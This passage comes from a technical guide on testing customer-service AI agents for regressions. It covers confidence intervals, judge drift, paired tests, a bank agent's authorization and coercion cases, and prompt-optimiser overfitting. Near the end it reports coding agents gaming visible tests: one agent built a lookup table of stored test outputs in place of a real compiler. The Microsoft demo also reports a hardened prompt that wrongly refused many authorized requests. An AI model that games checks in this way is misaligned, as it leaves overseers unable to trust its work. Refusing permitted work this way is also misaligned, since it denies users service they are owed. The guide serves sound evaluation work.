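where p_base and p_new are the old and new versions' probabilities of passing, and δ is the smallest fall that matters to the team. With δ set at 5 percentage points, a fall from 98% to 96% doesn't count and a fall from 98% to 90% does.

A team can only estimate these probabilities, so Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. Suppose an agent has to meet a rule in at least 85% of runs. If it passes 45 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 96%. That range includes 85%, so the result is inconclusive. If it passes 180 of 200, the observed rate is still 90%, but the interval starts just above 85%, so the agent passes.

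These are Wilson intervals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports simulations in which Wilson and Bayesian intervals were reliable with small samples, while the textbook interval based on the normal distribution was not. The textbook formula is worst when there are no failures, because it gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail.

### What to hold fixed

A change in the test can look exactly like a change in the agent. The shop should therefore store these items with every result:

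| Item | What to store | What an unnoticed change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Exact text and expected conduct | Harder cases look like a regression |
| Tool data | Database contents, tool results, test date | A 30-day-old order becomes a late one |
| Simulated user | Model and instructions | A milder fraudster looks like an improvement |
| Judge | Model version, rubric, threshold | A more lenient judge hides a regression |
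| Agent settings | Model version, prompt, temperature, reasoning | The test covers an agent that customers never meet |

Turning an agent's reasoning on or off can change its test results, which is easy to overlook. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If the shop tests its agent with reasoning on and then turns reasoning off to save money, the test results may no longer apply.

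Model providers can also update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The shop should use a dated model version if it can. Otherwise, it can run the old and new versions of its agent on the same day to separate the effect of its own change from the effect of the provider's.

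The most misleading case is a judge that changes together with the agent. Take the judge from the earlier example, which catches 90% of violations and clears 95% of clean runs. In February the true violation rate is 4%, and the judge flags 8.4% of runs. In March the true rate doubles to 8%, but the team has also switched to a better judge that clears 99% of clean runs:

0.08 × 0.90 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 8.1%

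The reported rate has fallen slightly even though the agent has become twice as bad. To correct for this, a team can have the new judge score the stored February traces too. It would flag 4.6% of them, which would make the rise to 8.1% clear. Keeping every trace makes this comparison possible without running the old agent again. ASSERT supports this kind of rescoring because it writes traces and scores to separate files.

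Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. For a violation rate, they cancel only partly. False alarms on clean runs mostly cancel, but the judge's errors still shrink the difference, multiplying it by sensitivity + specificity − 1. For the February judge this factor is 0.85, so a true rise of 4 percentage points is measured as 3.4.

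### How many runs are enough

If an agent's true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 4.1% for 72 runs and 5.8% for 50. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember. To show that the refund agent skips the identity check in less than 1% of such cases, the shop needs 299 runs without a failure.

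Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, proposes two thresholds for repeating each test. An ordinary test should pass at least 90% of 10 runs. A high-risk test, such as one on personal data or authorization, should pass all of 50. Rehan recommends these numbers for production but did not evaluate them. Their consequences are easy to calculate, though:

| True pass rate of the test | Chance of passing at least 9 of 10 | Chance of passing 50 of 50 |
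|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | Below 0.1% |
| 90% | 74% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 91% | 8% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 61% |
| 99.9% | Above 99.9% | 95% |

The first rule is lenient on individual tests. If the agent fails a test one time in five, the rule still accepts it about 38% of the time. Yet the rule is too strict for a large suite. If the shop has 20 ordinary tests and the agent passes each 95% of the time, all 20 meet the rule only about one time in six. A team will then be tempted to rerun the failures until they pass, which would make the rule worthless. The second rule is much better at catching a bad agent, but it blocks an agent with a 1% failure rate 39% of the time, which the shop may want when the failure is giving a refund to a thief.

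Detecting a change takes more runs than most teams expect. Bhardwaj gives this formula for the number of runs per version:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_b(1 − p_b) + p_c(1 − p_c)] / δ²

Here p_b and p_c are the old and new pass rates and δ is the difference between them. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching a real fall, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.282. In terms of violation rates, this gives:

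| Old violation rate | New violation rate | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | About 50 |
| 5% | 15% | About 150 |
| 5% | 10% | About 470 |
| 1% | 3% | About 835 |

Deliberately breaking an agent tends to produce much larger changes than these. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) removed the key safety rules from a system that handles support tickets and ran 60 cases from each of two datasets. The share of cases that met the policy fell by 97 percentage points in one dataset and 93 in the other. Sixty cases were plenty to detect drops that large, but this is little evidence that they would be enough to detect a rise in violations from 5% to 10%.

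### Comparing versions on the same cases

The formula above treats the two sets of runs as unrelated. If both versions face the same cases, the team can do better by looking at which cases changed. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a release process for agents in which decisions depend on these changes from pass to fail and from fail to pass.

Suppose the shop has 200 independent cases. The February version fails 10 and the March version fails 20:

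| | March passes | March fails |
|---|---|---|
| February passes | 178 | 12 |
| February fails | 2 | 8 |

An ordinary comparison of 5% with 10% gives a p-value of about 0.06. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good, and many researchers use 0.05 as the cut-off.) McNemar's test ignores the 186 cases on which the versions agree and asks whether the 14 flips are lopsided. If nothing had changed, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With m flips, of which k go in the rarer direction, the exact two-sided p-value is

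p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2ᵐ

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m flips. Here m is 14 and k is 2, so p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 16,384 = 0.013. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends this test for pass-or-fail verdicts on agents.

Pairing helps here because both versions failed eight of the same cases. If they had failed different cases, there would be 30 flips, split 20 to 10, and the p-value would be about 0.10. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that pairing reduces noise as long as the two versions tend to fail the same questions, which is likely for two versions of one agent.

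The test does not show which of the 12 newly failed cases got worse. The agent fails some of them now and then in both versions. To find out which got worse, the shop can run each version ten more times on each of the 12 cases. It should leave the original runs out of this count, because it picked the cases for having passed in February and failed in March.

Running every case several times also reduces noise, but only up to a limit if the aim is to learn how the agent handles customers' requests in general. In an example by Miller, two runs per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. This limit doesn't apply if the aim is only to learn whether the agent got worse on these 200 cases.

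Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how freely it varies its wording. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can make the average score noisier, because the model may now be always right or always wrong on a question it used to answer correctly 60% of the time.

### Similar cases and repeated alarms

All these calculations assume that cases are independent, but generated cases often aren't. If a model writes one story about a late refund and then rewords it five times, an agent that misunderstands the story will probably fail all six versions. Kaplan's tests also use six paraphrases of each question, so the analysis treats each question, rather than each paraphrase, as the independent unit. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly scores within a group are correlated. On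 one reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones.

The formula for a panel of judges with correlated errors works here too. Suppose 72 cases consist of 12 stories in six versions each, and results within a story have a correlation of 0.5. They are then worth about

72 / (1 + 5 × 0.5) = 21

independent cases. No failures among 21 would allow a true failure rate of almost 14%, not 4.1%. Repeated runs of one case form a cluster too, so 40 cases run five times each are not 200 observations.

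Treating every turn as independent can make chance differences look like regressions. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) tested this on 8,537 turns by 1,136 users of a business-analysis agent. Ren and Ahn split the users at random into two halves, 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any difference the test flagged was a false alarm. A test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits.

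With seven measures, independent tests with a 5% error rate each would raise at least one false alarm only about 30% of the time. Most of the excess false alarms must therefore come from dependence between turns, since a few heavy users can move a rate on their own. When Ren and Ahn counted by user and set the alarm thresholds using half of the splits, false alarms on the other half fell to 4.5%.

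The corrected test is much less sensitive. It has an 80% chance of detecting a regression only if the share of failed turns rises from 3.6% to at least 6.8%, or the share of requests that users had to repeat rises from 13.6% to at least 31.7%. Ren and Ahn conclude that at current traffic their check catches only large regressions.

The shop can run a similar check by testing the February agent twice and comparing the scores. Kaplan calls this a null test. If the two runs differ by 3 points, a 3-point rise in March is no reason to worry.

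Testing many behaviour classes at once makes a false alarm more likely, even if the cases are independent. With six classes and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest of the six p-values with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The March result above, with a p-value of 0.013, would exceed the first limit of 0.0083 if it came from one class out of six. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, offers this correction and the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised.

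It is better to score each class of behaviour separately than to rely on one overall score. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the average across seven classes did not move although two of them had clearly shifted. An uncorrected alarm in one class is a reason to run that class again with new cases. For a rule about fraud, a missed regression does far more harm than an unnecessary rerun.

### Microsoft's bank agent

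In a Microsoft demonstration published in August 2026, a written rule required a bank-support agent to have verified authorization before reading or changing any record with a sensitive risk tier, such as a VIP customer's. The agent's existing check enforced this rule for deposit accounts, even new VIP ones, but not for the loan, brokerage and client-record services added later. ASSERT exposed the gap with cases that varied the type of record, the request and the pressure from the user.

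Microsoft then froze 72 prompts and ran three versions of the agent on them:

| Version | Violations | Inferred count |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 8% | 6 of 72 |
| Defensive prompt | 6% | 4 of 72 |
| Rule enforced in code | 0% | 0 of 72 |

No version refused a legitimate request. The counts in the last column are inferred from the rounded percentages, assuming each rate covers all 72 prompts.

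These counts are very weak evidence that the defensive prompt helped, with a p-value between 0.50 and 0.75 depending on which prompts the two versions failed. The coded rule fixed all six original failures and caused no new ones, which gives a p-value of 0.03. That is reasonable evidence for a single comparison planned in advance, but it would not be significant after Holm's correction for three comparisons. The defensive prompt had four failures and the coded rule had none, a difference with a p-value of 0.125.

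The best reason to trust the coded rule is that it applies the same test to every service, using the risk tier in the result of a tool call, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Its weak point is the data, because the published code treats a record without a risk tier as "standard". If the bank adds a service that doesn't supply the tier, the rule will let its records through, much as the deposit check missed the loans. A clean result on 72 prompts is no evidence against this failure unless one of the prompts involves such a record.

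The second problem was coercion, in which a user claims authority that nobody has verified. These requests were otherwise well formed, and no data field distinguished them from legitimate ones, so Microsoft could not write a fixed rule. The original prompt already explained that proving your identity doesn't prove you have permission, and the agent also looked for suspicious keywords. Microsoft compared this version with a hardened prompt and with a classifier, a model that decides whether to let a request through. It froze 120 new cases for the comparison so that it wouldn't test the fixes on the examples that had inspired them.

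Both fixes reduced the observed violations to 0%, so a team that measured only violations would have seen no difference between them. But the agent with the hardened prompt failed on 47% of acceptable conduct, for example by refusing authorized requests, compared with 27% for the agent with the classifier. Microsoft writes that the classifier improved on this measure, but the caption to its results gives the original agent the same 27%, so the improvement is only over the hardened prompt.

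The strength of the evidence depends on how many of the 120 cases tested acceptable conduct, which Microsoft doesn't state. The counts below are again inferred from rounded percentages. The range of p-values covers every degree of overlap between the cases the two versions wrongly blocked, from complete to none.

| Cases behind the rate | Wrongly blocked by the hardened prompt | Wrongly blocked by the classifier | p-value |
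|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 56 | 32 | Below 0.001 to 0.014 |
| 60 | 28 | 16 | Below 0.001 to 0.10 |
| 30 | 14 | 8 | 0.03 to 0.29 |

Some overlap is likely, since a request that sounds pushy should be difficult for both versions. The classifier therefore probably does block less legitimate work, although the gap could be much smaller or larger than 20 points. The two results of zero violations are weaker evidence, because if 60 of the cases were coercive, each fix could still have a true violation rate of up to 4.9%. Microsoft presents all these results as an illustration of the workflow, not as an estimate of how often such failures happen in production.

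### Frozen or regenerated cases

Microsoft could compare versions because it ran them all on the same cases. A frozen suite also lets a developer open one case and see what changed. But it goes out of date, because a suite frozen in February contains no fraud tricks invented or products launched after that.

Developers also overfit to the test cases, even without meaning to. Suppose they try 20 edits to the agent's prompt on the same 100 cases, and none changes the true violation rate of 10%. If the runs fail independently, the best of the 20 will still show a rate of about 5% on average. The team will ship that edit, and customers will see no improvement. Testing the chosen edit on fresh cases would expose the mistake.

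Regenerating the suite for each version keeps it fresh but adds noise. If the true violation rate stays at 10%, the rates measured on two independent sets of 100 cases can easily differ by 8 points by chance, and by more if one set happens to be harder. Results also varied in Rehan's experiments, where each trial used newly generated tests and the number of tests varied by 10% to 30%. For a support agent built from a revised specification, the average pass rate on tests held back for checking was 62.5%, with a standard deviation of 16 points across two successful trials. Some of that variation came from the agent's prompt, which was also new in each trial.

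The shop can combine the two approaches by running a frozen suite on every change and occasionally generating new cases to run on both the old and the new version. The comparison on the new cases is still paired, but it takes twice as many runs as testing the new version alone.

A team can also add cases to a frozen suite. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends adding a case for each failure a team has fixed and never dropping a failing case just to get a version through. People may retire a case after a review if it has become obsolete, for instance because the shop has extended its refund period to 45 days. An agent that then gives a refund on day 40 has not regressed, because the rule has changed. Whenever the cases change, the team needs a new baseline, so it should also run the old version on any added cases.

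### Cheaper regression tests

Running hundreds of conversations after every edit is slow and expensive. In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to reduce the cost, most of which stop the tests early or run fewer cases.

Sequential tests stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent passes 90% of runs or only 80%, with a 5% chance of rejecting a good agent and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each pass multiplies the score by 0.8/0.9, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. The shop accepts the agent when the score falls to 0.105 and rejects it when the score reaches 18. The test can end after 20 runs if they all pass, or after five if they all fail. On average it takes about 55 runs, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed size.

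Bhardwaj reports that such a test cut the number of runs from 100 to 22. But the agents in these experiments passed every run, and a sequential test with no failures always stops after the same number of runs. The result therefore shows how quickly the test clears a faultless agent, but not whether it catches a regression. Bhardwaj also turned each trace into a "fingerprint" of features such as tool use and length, and detected 86% of changes that the pass rate had missed. Since no pass rate had fallen, these were changes in style or method. When testing against a behaviour specification, such changes are a reason to look at the traces, but they don't show that the agent broke a rule.

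A team can't get the same savings by stopping an ordinary test as soon as the result looks significant. With five evenly spaced looks at the data, a test with a nominal 5% error rate gives a false alarm about 14% of the time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction from clinical trials that sets a stricter limit for every look. On a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text, the paper reports saving 80% of the cost by stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 points.

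*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating a test once a Bayesian estimate is precise enough. In nine settings with about 2,000 planned runs each, it removed 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The target in these settings was a range of 5 points, which is far too coarse to tell a violation rate of 1% from one of 3%. The tool is more cautious when the measured rate is below 1%, but none of the nine settings had a rate that low, and Pilditch tested this feature separately.

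The other approach is to run only part of the suite. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied 574 test runs of a data-analysis agent at Meta, where the full benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours. With 200 questions, the estimated pass rate was off by this much on average:

| How the 200 questions were chosen | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
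| At random | 1.8 |
| A fixed set spread evenly over easy and hard questions | 1.4 |
| Adaptively, based on the answers so far | 1.0 |

She and Lin nevertheless used the fixed set because it is simpler to run and every version answers the same questions, so developers can see which answers changed. They advise choosing a new set after major changes to the agent and running the full benchmark from time to time.

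They also tried skipping questions with stable past results and assuming the result would be the same. This was the least accurate method, with an error of 4.6 points when it ran 39% of the questions. It is especially bad for regression testing. If the refund agent has passed every fraud case for six months, this method would skip those cases and count them as passes.

In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) use old traces to choose 10% of the tasks in a coding benchmark. They group tasks by whether the agent passed them before, then pick those with the most typical traces in each group. This reduced the tokens used in six runs from 3.44 billion to 345 million and kept the median error below 5%. The method suits a team tracking an overall score, but because it favours typical cases,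 it may well leave out the request for $200.01. Neither study measured how many regressions the smaller suites would miss.

*CASPER* instead begins by running the groups of cases that the change is most likely to affect. If the shop rewrites its fraud instructions, the fraud cases would run first. The method's published tests are on software repair, so its value for a customer-service agent is still unknown.

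Some checks need no language model. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (2026) ran 225 checks on the fixed code around an agent in 2.4 seconds, while a single live conversation with the same agent typically took 73 seconds. Chawla and Koul replay recorded runs, so a developer can change one component and take everything else from the recording. On six recorded failures, full replay gave identical results 20 times in a row without calling a model. The shop could use both methods after every edit to test a new refund limit written in code. Neither method can predict what a new model will write to a customer. The 225 checks also missed two real regressions outside their coverage.

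## Building an agent against its own tests

A team can use its test suite to build an agent as well as to check one. It runs the tests, edits the prompt to fix the failures, and repeats this until every test passes. A language model can do the editing. This saves a lot of trial and error, but because the edits are made to pass the tests, the prompt can pass them without producing the behaviour they are meant to check.

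Suppose every late refund request in the shop's test suite is about headphones. A prompt with the rule "decline refunds on headphones after 30 days" passes all of these tests, but the agent still refunds a 50-day-old kettle. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the editor fixes the failures they saw. *TextReg* (2026) uses the term "rule narrowing" for prompts that fill up with patches like this one, which fit a few training cases.

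### Test-Driven AI Agent Definition

Rehan's method, Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD), automates this way of building an agent and adds safeguards against such shortcuts. Engineers write a specification, one coding agent (an agent that writes and runs software) turns it into tests, and another edits the prompt until the tests pass. Rehan compares this to compiling source code into a program that can run.

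The specification is a structured text file that lists the tools, the policies in order of priority, a decision tree, the format of the agent's replies, guidance on vague terms, and mistakes that the tests must catch. A shortened version for the shop might look like this:

```
tools:
  issue_refund: only after confirm_identity succeeds
policies:   # highest priority first
  - pass suspected fraud to a person
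  - confirm identity before any refund
decision_tree:
  - {if: signs of fraud, then: HANDOVER}
  - {if: identity not confirmed, then: ASK_AGAIN}
  - {if: past day 30, then: DECLINE}
  - {if: over $200, then: HANDOVER}
  - {if: none of these, then: REFUND}
response: [decision, node_id, evidence, user_message]
test_guidance:
  signs of fraud: new email address or card within seven days
mutation_intents:
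  - SKIP_IDENTITY_CHECK
```

To write the tree, the shop has to settle questions that its three rules leave open, such as what to do with a request above $200. This version of the tree sends those requests to a person.

The test-writing agent follows every branch of the tree to its end. Rehan recommends at least one test of each CheckList type for each decision. For the 30-day limit, these could be a request on day 45, the same request in different words, and the same request on day 12, which the agent being tested must now pay.

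For each expectation, the test writer must cite the clause that requires it. The tests use scripted messages and fixed tool results, with no simulated user or model judge. The agent has to answer through a tool called `respond`, so a program can read its decision from a labelled field. This makes scoring repeatable, but an agent could enter "DECLINE" in that field while telling the buyer that the money is on its way, so the shop would need to check the message separately.

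The test data also contains marker values, such as the made-up social security number "999-00-1234" in a customer's record. If that string appears in a reply, the agent has leaked personal data.

### Editing the prompt until the visible tests pass

The prompt-editing agent sees only some of the tests, the visible ones, and works in a loop:

1. It runs all the visible tests.
2. It groups the failures by cause, such as a missing identity check or tools called in the wrong order.
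3. It makes the smallest edit that should fix the largest group.
4. It runs the tests again, and stops when they all pass or after six rounds.

When fewer than ten tests fail, the agent reruns only those, up to eight times, which cuts the wait from minutes to seconds. It may also rewrite the tool descriptions. In Rehan's example, "Verify user identity" becomes an instruction to call this tool first, before any account change, and to refuse if the check fails.

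The remaining 30% to 60% of the tests are hidden. They include rewordings of the visible tests, versions with a single condition changed, and boundary cases such as an order exactly at the refund limit. The editing agent works in a container (an isolated software environment) that doesn't include the hidden tests, and it can't change the visible ones. In the headphones example, a hidden test about a late kettle would show that the rule is too narrow.

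Hidden tests stay useful only while nobody uses them to edit the prompt. For agents in production, Rehan suggests moving failed hidden tests into the visible set and building the agent again. The team then needs new hidden tests, because the agent has been built to pass the old ones. Using test examples to edit the prompt can raise scores on them substantially. In an experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a prompt optimiser reached 95.3% accuracy on the test examples when it received them as feedback and 73.4% when it didn't.

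### Planting faults in the prompt

Hidden tests check the agent, but the team also needs to know whether the visible tests can detect a faulty agent. After the build, a third coding agent writes faulty versions of the finished prompt, each with one plausible mistake from the specification's list, such as letting buyers skip the identity check. In this technique, called mutation testing, a test suite catches a mistake if at least one test fails on the faulty version.

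A faulty instruction may have no effect, so a separate probe first checks that it changes the agent's behaviour. If five attempts at a fault all fail this check, TDAD leaves that fault out of the score. For example, if the shop lists seven faults, six take effect and the visible suite catches five of those six, the mutation score is 5/6, or 83%.

Bhardwaj also defines a mutation score for agents, but calculates it separately for faults in the prompt, the tools, the model and the context. For example, a tool fault at the shop could be a `find_order` result with no delivery date. The theory behind the score assumes that tests which catch simple faults also catch complicated ones, but the headphones case shows how this can fail. The headphone tests would catch a fault that removes the 30-day limit entirely, so the score would count that fault as caught, yet the same suite passes the prompt that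 enforces the limit only for headphones.

Generating more tests may not help much. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examined test suites that language models wrote for ordinary code and found correlations of only −0.11 to 0.10 between the number of tests and the mutation score.

### Moving to a second specification

Policies change, so Rehan also tested how well an agent works after it is updated to a new version of its specification. Each second version made two or three related changes, such as a stricter policy or a new tool with its own branch. The support agent, for instance, gained a tool for flagging abuse. The editing agent started from the first version's finished prompt and got only tests for the new specification. Rehan then tested the finished agent on earlier behaviour that should not have changed.

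TDAD's scores are all simple fractions:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Visible pass rate | Visible tests passed / all visible tests |
| Hidden pass rate | Hidden tests passed / all hidden tests |
| Mutation score | Working faults that fail at least one visible test / all working faults |
| Spec update regression score | Unchanged first-version tests that the second-version agent passes / all such tests |
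| Reliability pass rate | Runs of one test that pass / all runs of that test |

A spec update regression score below 100% doesn't prove that the update broke anything, because the first-version agent may already have failed some of the unchanged tests. Rehan did not measure the reliability pass rate.

### What the builds achieved

Rehan specified four agents: one for customer support, one for data analysis, one that helps engineers respond to outages, and one that approves expenses. Their decision trees had 10 to 14 nodes, and a typical build had 34 to 53 visible tests and 42 to 45 hidden ones. Rehan built both versions of each agent three times, for 24 builds in total, with new tests each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the model used in every role, including the finished agent.

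| Agent | Successful builds (version 1, version 2) | Hidden pass rate (version 1, version 2) | Mutation score (version 1, version 2) | Earlier behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 3 of 3, 2 of 3 | 97.6%, 62.5% | 100%, 100% | 94.2% |
| Data analysis | 3 of 3, 2 of 3 | 96.6%, 88.3% | 94.4%, 100% | 98.7% |
| Outages | 2 of 3, 2 of 3 | 95.2%, 80.3% | 85.7%, 100% | 97.3% |
| Expenses | 3 of 3, 1 of 3 | 99.2%, 81.8% | 100%, 100% | 100% |
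| **All** | **11 of 12, 7 of 12** | **97.3%, 77.7%** | **95.9%, 100%** | **97.2%** |

A build typically took 30 to 60 minutes and cost $2 to $3. The starting prompts had passed between 0% and 90% of the visible tests, and the loop clearly improved on that. The first versions also did well on the hidden tests. The second versions did much worse on them, and one support agent that had passed every visible test passed only 51.1% of the hidden ones.

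All the averages, including the costs, cover only successful builds, so the 77.7% describes seven of the twelve second-version builds and leaves out the five that never passed all their visible tests. Twelve attempts are too few to estimate the success rate well. For 7 out of 12, the 95% confidence interval is about 32% to 81%, and the difference from 11 out of 12 has a p-value of about 0.15.

A build also counts as successful after a single clean run. Suppose an agent fails each of 47 visible tests 5% of the time. It has a 9% chance of passing them all in one run, and a 43% chance of passing them all at least once over six rounds of edits that change nothing. Repeated runs of the same version would show that it still fails some tests.

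The hidden pass rate may have fallen because the editing agent overfitted to the visible tests, the new specifications were harder, or some of the hidden tests were wrong. A wrong hidden test is easier to miss than contradictory visible tests, because it only lowers the score, while they prevent the build from succeeding. Someone would have to read the hidden failures to find the cause, and Rehan reports no such review.

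The hidden tests also come from the same test writer as the visible ones, so both sets will share any misreading of the policy. The hidden pass rate shows whether an agent's behaviour carries over to new wordings and conditions, but a person still has to check that the tests match the policy.

Rehan did not test any of the safeguards alone or compare TDAD with other ways of writing prompts. TDAD uses hidden tests and planted faults only after a build, so they don't influence the editing. They can reveal a prompt that games the visible tests, but someone has to act on the result.

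*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites TDAD's 97% regression score as evidence that changing a specification doesn't make an agent less dependable. That claim is too strong. Earlier behaviour mostly survived in the seven successful builds, but five other attempts to update an agent produced no finished agent.

### Contradictory tests and unnoticed faults

Two of the five failed second-version builds had conflicting tests, and the other three ran out of rounds. Logs survive for four of the six failed builds across both versions, and in each of these the agent failed only one or two visible tests at the end. Often, fixing one test broke another, and fixing that one broke the first again. Rehan suspects that these builds would have succeeded with more rounds or with help from a person, but more rounds can't resolve a real contradiction between tests.

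Rehan traces such conflicts to vague clauses. For example, when a user asks the data agent about "top customers", one test may require the agent to ask whether this means customers with the most orders or the most revenue, while another requires an immediate answer. No prompt can satisfy both. The specification's guidance field is meant to clarify such terms with examples, and the second version of the expenses agent needed careful guidance on when a manager had to approve a claim. If changes to the prompt keep fixing one test and breaking another, that is a sign that the policy needs clarifying.

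The visible tests missed two of the planted faults in some first-version builds. One fault let the outage assistant give advice without looking up the written procedure, and the tests missed it in both successful builds. The other let the data agent make up numbers, and the tests missed it in one build out of three. The finished prompts for these two agents passed 95.2% and 96.6% of the hidden tests on average, so the pass rates alone would not have revealed the gaps in the visible tests. The second-version suites caught both faults.

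The mutation scores are probably too high. Only 87% of the planned faults took effect, and Rehan acknowledges that leaving out the rest may hide some blind spots. If the suites would have missed every excluded fault, the average score across all successful builds would be roughly 85% instead of 97%. Chance failures can also raise the scores, because a faulty prompt counts as caught if any visible test fails, even one unrelated to the fault. If each of 47 tests fails 1% of the time by chance, at least one will fail in 38% of runs. The shop could avoid this by counting a fault as caught only if a relevant test fails repeatedly.

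### How automatically written prompts overfit

Other experiments in 2026 examined what prompt optimisers write to raise a score. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA, in which a language model reads traces and feedback and then rewrites the prompt. The agent had to write research reports whose citations supported their claims. GEPA received feedback on 24 tasks and chose the best prompt using 24 others. The researchers then tested that prompt on 500 tasks about different topics.

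On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen prompt improved the agent's score by 0.202 on the tasks used to choose it, but by only 0.079 on the 500 new ones. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to luck in choosing among several prompts with only 24 tasks and a noisy judge. Nearly half of the prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, but these seem to have added almost nothing to the score. Even on the 24 questions that GEPA had trained on, the score rose by only 0.090, and the measure of correct answers stayed at 0.92. The agent already answered most of those questions correctly, so memorised answers could help little. They could matter more in a harder suite.

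Scores on new tasks rose by between 0.079 and 0.130 in three separate optimisations. Detailed feedback seems to have been important. The prompts improved the score on new tasks by 0.075 when GEPA received separate comments on each aspect of the citations, but the score fell by 0.021 when it received a single number. Each result is the average of only two optimisations, but together they suggest that the shop should give an editing model the verdict on each rule instead of one overall violation rate.

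A small development set can also hide a difference between two prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but on 120 held-out examples one got ten more right than the other, a difference of 8.34 percentage points.

A prompt that keeps growing is a warning sign that it may not work well on new cases. In *SAGE* (2026), an optimiser kept adding rules for telling similar cases apart on one benchmark until its prompt reached about 12,000 tokens, and the prompt carried over poorly to the test set. The prompts from two rival methods stopped growing at about 3,000 tokens. On another benchmark, the same optimiser found more precise fixes and produced the shortest prompts.

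*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) reports similar growth in the prompt of an agent that works on a computer's command line. GEPA expanded the prompt from 5 lines to 103, mostly with lessons about particular tasks. The agent's pass rate on the 12 tasks used for tuning rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On those 12 tasks plus 10 new ones, the tuned agent scored 54.5% and the original 56.8%. The researchers describe this as negative transfer, but with two runs of each task, the difference is 24 passes against 25 out of 44. On the new tasks alone, the figures imply 7 passes out of 20 for the tuned agent and 10 for the original, a difference that could also be due to chance.

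The best result, 72.7% on the wider set, came from an optimiser that rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it could already do. The shop could easily adopt this rule, but the evidence for it is weak because the optimiser is the researchers' own product and the comparison covers only 22 tasks.

### When coding agents game the tests

TDAD's editing agent writes instructions, but most research on gaming tests concerns agents that write programs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes "visible-test overfitting", in which an agent writes code that depends on details of the tests, such as a sample input or the name of a test file.

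Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this on 30 large programming tasks. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check features separately, while the held-out tests combine them in ways the specification already requires. The researchers measure

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and returned the stored answer whenever it recognised an input. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search process discarded that compiler because the table passed more of the visible tests.

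Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping records couldn't use columns from a second table. Zhao and colleagues call every gap between the two scores reward hacking, but this one could equally have come from an agent that tried and failed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) states that passing visible tests and failing held-out ones isn't enough to show reward hacking, so somebody has to look at what the agent did.

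Making the visible tests more like the held-out ones had mixed results. Adding tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points for the database task but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler.

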